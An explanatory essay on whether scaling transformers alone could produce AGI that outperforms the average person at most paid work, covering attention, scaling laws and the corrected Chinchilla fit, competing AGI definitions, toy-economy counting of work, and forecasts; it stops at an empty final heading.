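# Whether scaling transformers alone could produce AGI that does most paid work better than the average person

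## Transformers, scaling and what "alone" can mean

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly all leading AI models now use it. Scaling means increasing a model's size, training data and computation without changing the method. Some researchers think scaling transformers alone could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), while others expect AGI to require new ways of learning or a different kind of network. A modest definition of AGI is a system that does most profitable tasks better than the average person. A more demanding definition requires the system to do every such task better than any person.

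People in this dispute often mean different things by "alone". On the strict reading, the architecture stays the same, the model is trained only to predict the next piece of text, and only the parameters, data and compute grow. On the broad reading, the network is still a transformer, but developers may train it by any method and connect it to tools, notes and other software. A person can consistently answer no to the strict question and yes to the broad one.

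### One sentence through a transformer

Given the unfinished sentence "The nurse dropped the cup and it", a language model first cuts it into tokens, the units it reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or, in models that accept pictures, a patch of an image. If each word here is one token, the sentence has seven. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. It added to each a second vector that marks the token's position, because the network would otherwise have no information about word order.

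At this stage the vector for "it" carries nothing about cups. Attention is the step that brings the information over. From every token's vector the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of "it" with the key of each token to get a score, and the scores decide how much of each token's value flows into "it". For all tokens at once, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

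Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by the square root of dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. With invented scores of 3 for "cup", 1 for "nurse" and 0 for the other five tokens, the weights are 0.72, 0.10 and just under 0.04 each. The result for "it" is the weighted average of the seven values, so most of it comes from the value for "cup". Training sets the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values, and the rule that "it" refers to the cup has to come from those numbers, because nobody programs it.

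In a model that generates text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because otherwise the network could copy the word it should be predicting. Several attention operations, or heads, run side by side with different numbers (Vaswani and colleagues used eight). A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The attention heads and feed-forward network together make up a layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at "it" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Broke" should get a high probability and "sang" a low one. The program picks a token, adds it to the sentence and runs the network again.

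A transformer processes every position of a training text at the same time, whereas older recurrent networks had to finish one position before starting the next. This suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight such chips, and it beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation. But attention compares every token with every other, so the computation needed grows with the square of the text's length, and a fixed stack of layers limits how much the network can compute per token.

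Three quantities describe how big such a model is. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to set them. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, which is about 3 × 10²³ operations, or roughly six per parameter per training token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once, which is 2,048 for GPT-3. Text outside the window can affect a prediction only through the parameters, if the model was trained on it.

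### The scaling hypothesis

The 2017 transformer had one half that processed a sentence and another that generated its translation. OpenAI used only the generating half for the first GPT in 2018. That model had 12 layers, according to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and was pretrained to predict text. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger.

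GPT-3 is one of the cleanest published tests of scaling. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reused GPT-2's architecture, except that some attention reached only nearby tokens. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, kept falling along a smooth curve as compute grew. The curve held up to a hundred times the compute that earlier work had covered.

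The largest model, GPT-3, drew attention because it could pick up a task from its prompt. Brown and colleagues put a few worked examples in the context window and let the model continue the text, without changing any parameters. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The higher score beat the 68.0% of a system trained for such questions and equipped with a searchable store of documents. When the task was to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, against an earlier best of 68.0%. Size did not always make up for the lack of task-specific training. On Natural Questions, which requires detailed knowledge of Wikipedia, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, while a specially trained model with about a sixteenth of its parameters scored 36.6%.

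Gwern, an independent writer on AI, took these results as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, in which AGI also needs very large networks but researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

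The argument that Gwern calls the pretraining thesis is that learning to predict text should lead to general intelligence. A model's error, in bits per character, is how much information it still lacks about what comes next. Blind guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Knowing how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, and knowing which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are smaller and require harder knowledge. Always matching "he" and "she" to the right name, rather than guessing, reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits. Remembering ten sentences later that someone in a story has died reduces it by far less. People reach about 0.7 bits on the same task. According to the thesis, a model that matched them on every text would need whatever understanding people use to do it.

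Gwern had long found this argument hard to refute but also hard to believe. It describes what a model with human-level loss would have to know, but leaves open whether training can reach that loss. There might not be enough text in the world, the model might use up its capacity on ever more surface facts, or the architecture might stop improving with scale. GPT-3 weakened the last of these worries, at least over the range that Brown and colleagues covered. It did less to resolve another problem, which Gwern admitted. The curves predicted GPT-3's loss, but nobody had predicted which abilities would come with it, and Gwern did not claim to know what the next drop in loss would bring. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern judged that the hypothesis was holding up.

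### How developers build a model now

GPT-3 had almost no training beyond pretraining, the stage in which a model sees the start of a text and predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers can use so much text because it already contains the correct next tokens, so nobody has to label it.

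After pretraining, present-day models also go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they attempt tasks and an algorithm adjusts them toward the attempts that score well. The score may come from people who compare two answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company pretrained the model on web pages, code, images, audio and video, then trained it further using examples of instructions, human preferences, and RL on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

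When in use, a model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and each token of that reasoning requires another pass through the network. Developers call the computation used at this stage inference compute. They also put the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory files and a loop to work in. When the model writes a request, such as to run a program, the scaffold carries it out and pastes the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. The scaffold can also save the model's notes and put them back in the window at the next session, without changing the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that, in the company's own tests, the model ran engineering projects for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, each working on part of a job.

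Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May 2026, is still a transformer, according to the company's model cards. For its architecture, the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. That card describes a mixture-of-experts, "transformer-based model". Anthropic discloses less. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the account of training describes a large language model that went through pretraining and post-training, but does not name an architecture.

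The transformer has also changed since 2017. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many parallel feed-forward networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the mixture-of-experts version of Google's open model Gemma 4 has 25.2 billion parameters but uses about 3.8 billion for any one token. Of its 30 layers, 25 attend only to a sliding window of nearby tokens. GPT-3 already restricted some of its attention in a similar way, so these are refinements of the design. Still, Google DeepMind credits changes in architecture with part of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over earlier models, and on the strict reading that part does not count as scaling.

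### Sorting cases under the two readings

| Case | "Alone", strict reading | "Alone", broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with more parameters, data and compute | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with mixture-of-experts layers | Arguable | Yes |
| A transformer that has also gone through RL | No | Yes |
| A transformer with a notes file | No | Yes |
| A transformer that writes text by diffusion | No | Yes |
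| A network that mixes attention with other ways of linking tokens | No | Arguable |

People are most likely to misunderstand each other about the notes file. A transformer network forgets everything between sessions, but a system built around one may not, because the scaffold carries the notes from one session to the next. Whether rereading notes counts as learning is a separate question.

A transformer can be trained on tasks other than next-token prediction. A text diffusion model, for example, drafts a whole block of text and refines it over several passes, so its training task is different. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) page lists one such model's architecture as a transformer.

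The last row is a borderline case. Some networks use attention in part of their layers and another mechanism, such as recurrence, in the rest. Taken literally, the broad reading does not count these networks as transformers. If AGI came from one of them, people whose actual claim is that AGI needs no conceptual breakthrough could reasonably count it as a transformer without weakening that claim much, but people who have argued for years that attention is not enough could reasonably say it proved them right.

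The older debate also blurs the strict and broad questions. A LessWrong essay, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, argues against the idea that GPT will lead to AGI and names Gwern among those who had made the case for it. Its author expected larger GPTs to be useful, but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. This answers no to the strict question but leaves the broad one open, since the author allowed that such models might one day become "sub-systems in an AGI".

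Gwern did not fully defend the strict reading. Asked whether GPT is part of AGI, Gwern answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part." Gwern's essay treats simple RL algorithms on top of large networks as part of the scaling bet. It also describes a possible agent, built around a much larger transformer, that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. In an October 2025 note, Gwern judged that this had roughly come about. This picture is compatible with the LessWrong author's remark about sub-systems.

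Gwern and the LessWrong author still disagree about the strict reading of "alone". Gwern thought the last reductions in loss would bring the deepest abilities, while the LessWrong author expected text that sounds more like reasoning and thought little would come of it. Today's products are poor evidence on this question. Companies such as Google and Anthropic train their leading models further before release, so a good result does not show how much pretraining alone would have achieved.

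## Two thresholds for AGI: the average person at most paid work, or any person at all of it

People who agree on what "alone" allows can still disagree about whether a model is AGI, because they may require it to beat different people at different amounts of work. The lower threshold is beating the average person at most paid work, and the upper is beating anyone at all of it. The professional standard, work as good as a paid practitioner would deliver, falls between the two. Most tests of AI on real work measure performance against that standard, so their results don't directly show whether a model meets either threshold.

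### What the published definitions measure

The lower threshold resembles the best-known definition of AGI. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test a system against this definition, testers must first decide what several of its terms mean. "Humans" could mean average adults, people who do the job for a living, or the best in the field. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so the definition covers physical work unless someone excludes it. "Highly autonomous" limits how much help the system may have, but OpenAI doesn't specify the limit.

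OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Google DeepMind's researchers have mostly defined AGI by mental tasks, whether or not anyone pays for them. Google (2025) briefly describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This is slightly easier to meet than a requirement to "outperform" humans, since a tie is enough. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. The scale rates a system on performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality,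 or how wide a range of tasks it covers. A system can rate high on one and low on the other. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

An Emerging AGI, the lowest level on the scale, performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The Expert and Exceptional levels raise this to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging because they were Competent only at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code.

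"Levels of AGI" matches Competent AGI to most earlier ideas of AGI, but it places OpenAI's definition at the Exceptional level. This is a demanding reading of OpenAI's Charter, which says only "humans". That word could also mean typical workers, which would put the definition two levels lower, at Competent.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) moves further away from paid work. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of human abilities, to split intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each, so that a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A model that was perfect at the other nine abilities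 but had no such memory would score 90%.

An employer might not care about the missing 10%, because a model that rereads a client's file every morning could still be a good tax adviser. Hendrycks and colleagues test the underlying abilities because a system might solve more general tasks by compensating for a weakness. They describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their definition leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they do not present the score as a direct predictor of automation. A system could therefore reach 100% without knowing a trade, or do most paid work while scoring less. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

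Some researchers judge a system more by how it learned than by what it can do. Joscha Bach, one of the field's early advocates, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. By that standard, a model that could do every job in the economy would still not count as AGI if it had needed that much data to learn.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined how much the choice of definition matters by testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or efficiency of learning. It could not be judged under economic definitions, because that would require evidence that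 the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another reader might reach different verdicts, but it is fairly clear that more evidence about the models would not have settled the matter. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither Jensen Huang of NVIDIA nor Greg Brockman of OpenAI specified a definition or a test when they spoke in September 2026 of AGI having arrived.

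*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, treats general intelligence as a continuum that runs from AGI to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks. It defines a superintelligence as a system that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The upper threshold falls between these two points. A system that met it would outperform every individual at every paid task, but might still do worse than a large company or a whole research field.

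| Definition | Whom the system must match or beat | Which tasks | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Most |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Median skilled adult | Cognitive tasks | Most |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Tests of ten cognitive abilities | All |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | Median human | Cognitive tasks | Most |
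| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | Large groups of experts | All human activity | Virtually all |
| Lower threshold | Average person | Profitable tasks | Most |
| Upper threshold | Best person at each task | Profitable tasks | All |

### Better than whom

The average English-speaking adult cannot translate a Portuguese lease into English. A model that translates the rent correctly but gets the termination clause wrong does better than that adult, so it passes the lower threshold on this task. It still fails the professional standard, and a landlord who relied on the translation could lose a lot of money.

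The average adult has never trained for most specialist work, so a model can beat them at thousands of specialist tasks and still produce little that anyone should buy. But most adults can drive a van or calm an annoyed customer, so a model that does these things better than they do is already nearly as good as the people paid to do them. The lower threshold is therefore easiest to pass in occupations that take years to learn, and hardest in work that almost anyone can do.

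Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only adults who have the skill. They would compare a system's English writing, for example, with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. They would compare its translation of the lease with the work of people who can translate Portuguese. This standard is close to the professional one, although some of those people may never have translated for money.

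This restriction is easily lost when one paper borrows the definition from another. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with Competent AGI, but they describe it as "roughly the median individual performance of today's humans". The median translator would do much better on the lease than the median human. Anyone who reads that a system has reached Competent AGI needs to check which median it was compared with.

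To reach the upper threshold, a system has to outdo the best surgeon at surgery, the best tax lawyer at tax law, and the best person at every other paid task. No human could do that, and on a long enough list of specialist tasks, no human would qualify as a Competent AGI either. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this kind of comparison for their own definition, saying that they do not mean an aggregate of everyone's knowledge and skills. That seems right if the aim is to describe human-like intelligence, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. The upper threshold is more useful for asking whether people would still be better at any paid work.

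"Better" can also refer to quality, speed or cost. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model did nothing he could not do himself, but did it faster. Astra has not outperformed him if only quality counts, but it may have on an economic definition, because his time is worth money. An expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites set a stricter condition, that unaided machines do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that writes better contracts than any lawyer but costs more to run would pass a test based on quality but fail this one.

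The comparison also depends on which tools the person may use. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Drivers now have electronic safety aids, so comparing the car with someone who drives without them would not be very informative. But if the person may use the system being tested, they can hand in its answer unchanged and tie, so the system wins only if people make its work worse.

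Genewein and colleagues discuss a version of the stricter threshold as a possible definition of superintelligence, in which a large group of people adds virtually nothing to what the system achieves alone. They decide against it, partly because it could be much harder to meet. They also warn that human performance rises as tools and education improve. For either threshold, it makes sense to compare the system with a person who has the ordinary tools of the job but not the system.

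### Which tasks, and how many make "most"

Morris and colleagues do not require an AGI to do physical tasks, although they say that being able to do them would make a system more general. They suspect that OpenAI did not mean to require them either, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. They may be right, but the definition in OpenAI's Charter makes no exception for physical work. Much economically valuable work consists of lifting, cleaning, building and caring for people, so leaving it out changes the question to one about work on a computer.

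There is no agreed number for "most", which in ordinary English means anything over half. Morris and colleagues decline to set a number, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and treated success at eight as strong evidence of generality, according to the AGI Society.

A toy economy with invented numbers shows how much the "most paid work" threshold depends on how work is counted. It has four kinds of work, and the system being tested does better than the average person at the first two and worse at the other two.

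| Kind of work (toy economy) | Share of tasks | Share of wages | Does the system beat the average person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and software | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| Correspondence | 20% | 15% | Yes |
| Physical work | 45% | 30% | No |
| Face-to-face work | 15% | 15% | No |

If "most" means more than half, the system fails by share of tasks, because it wins only 20% + 20% = 40% of them. It passes by share of wages, because those tasks account for 40% + 15% = 55% of pay. Excluding physical work removes 45% of the tasks and 30% of the wages. The system then wins 40/55, or 73%, of the remaining tasks and 55/70, or 79%, of the remaining wages, so it passes by both measures even though its abilities haven't changed. If "most" means eight in ten, as Marcus and Brundage's rule might suggest, the system fails by both measures, with or without physical work.

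Neither way of counting is neutral. Tasks have no natural size, so a list can count "answer the post" as one task or as forty letters. Whoever writes the list can raise correspondence's share of the tasks by splitting it more finely. Counting hours avoids that problem but gives yet another result. If physical tasks take longer than letters, the system's share of hours could be well below 40%.

A share measured by wages is harder to inflate by rewriting a list, but the system itself can change wages. Suppose the system becomes so cheap that total pay for analysis and software halves, from 40 points to 20, while other wages stay the same. The system's two categories now receive 35 of the economy's 80 points in wages, or 44%. The system passed by wages before and now fails because it lowered pay for work it can do. Anyone who counts by wages should therefore use the wages from before the system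 arrived.

Suppose the system handles correspondence as well as a paid clerk, and its analysis is better than the average adult's but not as good as the average analyst's. It then meets the professional standard in only 20% of tasks, which account for 15% of wages. Excluding physical work raises these figures to 36% and 21%, still less than half. The system did much better against the lower threshold because the average adult is weakest in the highest-paid category.

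A system fails the upper threshold if it loses to any person at even one task, so it doesn't matter how the tasks are counted. The system loses to the average person at physical and face-to-face work, and therefore to the best person too. Leaving out physical work would not change the result, because the face-to-face work would remain. Some tasks might block the upper threshold permanently. People pay to hear a particular violinist or to confide in a human priest, and a machine might be unable to offer what they are paying for however well it performs. Failing at such tasks would be a poor reason to deny that a system was extremely capable, which is one drawback of requiring "every" task.

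Andrew Gordon Wilson and Yann LeCun, two machine-learning researchers at New York University, applied different thresholds in an exchange in July 2026. The toy economy shows how such an argument can continue even when both sides agree on what a system can do. Someone who uses the lower threshold and counts wages can call the toy system AGI, while someone who uses the upper threshold can deny that it is, because of the physical work. More test results would not settle the disagreement unless the system began to win all the work or lose most of what it had won. LeCun's technical case against language models concerns how they represent the physical world, and a person could accept all of it and still hold that the toy system passes the lower threshold by wages.

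### How much supervision

OpenAI includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, whereas Morris and colleagues treat it separately. Their scale of autonomy starts with a person who does everything and ends with a system that acts as an independent agent. In between, the AI may be a tool for small chores, a consultant that works when asked, an equal collaborator, or an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people may still choose a lower one, as when a school keeps AI out of an exam. Morris and colleagues also think a system should count as AGI once it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

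A system that needs close direction to work very well could therefore be an AGI to Morris and colleagues but not to OpenAI. How much this matters depends on how much direction the system needs. Suppose a contract normally takes a lawyer ten hours. If a model writes a draft that the lawyer can correct in one hour, the model has done most of the job. If the corrections take nine hours, it has done very little, even if the finished contract is equally good.

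The supervisor's skill also affects the result, so a test that lets experts correct the model's output measures the combined performance of expert and model. The average adult could read the model's translation of the Portuguese lease carefully and still miss the wrong termination clause. A professional translator would catch it, and the two together might meet the professional standard when the model alone did not.

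Allowing no supervision would be too strict, because human employees receive a brief, ask questions and have a manager who checks the result. Morris and colleagues list knowing when to ask for help among the abilities a general system needs, so a sensible question should not count as a failure. A fair rule is to give the system about as much help as a person in the same job would get. By that rule, the model that takes up nine hours of a lawyer's time has not done the lawyer's task.

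## What more pretraining buys

On the strict reading of "alone", a model can improve only through more pretraining. Developers can predict fairly well how much the loss will fall with more pretraining. It is much harder to predict how much more work the model could then do, and a good part of the disagreement about scaling comes from this second prediction.

### From compute to loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, averaged over every token in a test text. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 14% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.81 to about 16%.

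Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these cuts loss by about the same percentage. Some of the trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers did roughly this, and trained several of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3.

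In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers usually lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for all their runs. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached.

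Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

They also fitted a formula to the results:

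L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because a writer's next word is not always predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite network, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. More scaling can reduce those two penalties but not E.

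The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text would take 100 times as much compute, because compute grows with parameters times tokens. The penalties would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. The hundredfold increase in compute would therefore halve the part of the loss that scaling can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12.

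These values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the points in a chart in the original paper, then fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by about 13%. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla, so the practical advice still holds.

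In the corrected fit, E is 1.82, A is 482, B is 2,085, α is 0.348 and β is 0.366. The table extends both versions of the fit, with each row using ten times as many parameters and tokens as the row before.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
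| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.72 | 1.83 |

On the corrected fit, the first hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the removable loss, slightly more than before. But the floor is higher, so no amount of scaling would quite reach the 1.81 that the original fit predicted for 100 times the compute. The corrected floor is also uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula to only the smaller Chinchilla runs and got a floor, E, of about 1.91. All the rows are also extrapolations, because they lie beyond the largest model in the fit. The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern that each further hundredfold increase lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount than the one before.

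### From loss to ability

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Small models almost always fail at a task that a somewhat larger model often completes. Researchers call these abilities emergent, but they disagree about whether the jump happens in the model or comes from how the test is scored.

Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the steps succeed independently, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes 0.1% of tasks. At 70% per step it completes 3%, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 97% it completes 74%. If only whole tasks are scored, steady improvement on single steps looks like almost no progress followed by a leap. Sceptics about emergence think many reported leaps arise this way. Some could still be real, because a larger network might learn a new method that smaller networks never find.

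All-or-nothing marking is often right for paid work, because a client wants the whole contract to be correct. Knowing that performance on each step improves smoothly would help a forecaster only if someone had measured that performance in advance and knew how many steps the job had and whether the model could catch its own mistakes.

Loss is a poor guide to whether a model can do a job because it averages over all tokens, regardless of their importance. Suppose a 1,000-token lease depends on the word "not" in its termination clause, and a better model raises the probability of that word from 10% to 90%. The lease goes from usually wrong to usually right. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average over the lease falls by only about 0.002. The model could lower its average just as much by getting slightly better at punctuation, which would make no practical difference to a lawyer.

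So there is no formula that turns loss into a share of paid work. Such a formula would need a list of tasks, a weight for each (as in the toy economy), and a success rate for each task at every level of loss. Those rates would also have to hold for the finished product, which has usually gone through RL and has tools. A forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares loss with reaction time in people. Reaction time is related to intelligence, but equal improvements in reaction time don't correspond to equal gains in intelligence.

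OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still thinks loss is the most informative single measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other techniques build on intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, and he published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out the effects of RL (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

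oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary, gives some of Kaplan's figures pairing each model's loss with its score on an index of general capability. These figures show how far loss and ability can diverge.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

The losses are lower than Chinchilla's because the test text is different, so only the differences between these models' losses matter. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. This is about the closest the public figures come to showing the effect of more pretraining, though the two models may also differ in other ways. The reasoning model o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though its loss was higher than GPT-4.5's and only slightly lower than GPT-4o's.

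### Two forecasts and what happened next

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the argument as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer argues that test results had improved with scale over eight orders of magnitude, and that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The believer sees no reason why a trend that had held for so long should stop between mediocre and good reasoning.

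The sceptic replies that benchmark scores may be rising without measuring the abilities that matter. Many of the questions tested memory for facts that a search engine finds at once. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software, GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems and Claude 2 solved 4.8%. The sceptic also argues that text would run out long before models became good enough. Patel put a 70% probability on AGI by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together, and 30% on the sceptic being right. The 70% is therefore a forecast about something close to the broad reading of "alone".

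Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, were more doubtful in "AI scaling myths", a June 2024 essay on their site AI Snake Oil. They argued that people had wrongly taken the scaling laws to predict abilities, that developers had probably reached the limit of high-quality text, and that developers faced market pressure to build smaller models. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

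For a while events seemed to favour them. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes three news reports from late 2024 that said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, a forum post on the same reports, quotes OpenAI employees who found that a model called Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding.

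The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 fit this account. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet on the index in Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose from about 145 in March 2025 to 155 that December. For OpenAI at least, better prediction of text can explain little of that rise. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that pretraining would not drive progress in this period, but anyone who took their essay to mean that progress would stall was wrong.

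Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining has not reached a plateau. They also count against any claim that the limited supply of text had already stopped progress in 2024. They are weaker evidence for scaling, because better methods can also lower loss, and OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates without showing compute. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

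The sceptic's evidence about software has also become less convincing, now that models run engineering projects for days. But those models have had RL and work inside scaffolds, so their success supports the believer only on the broad reading. The objection to inferring abilities from a loss curve has held up better. Gwern had already conceded the point for GPT-3, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk and is quoted by thezvi, made it again about OpenAI's new curve.

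### How much text is left

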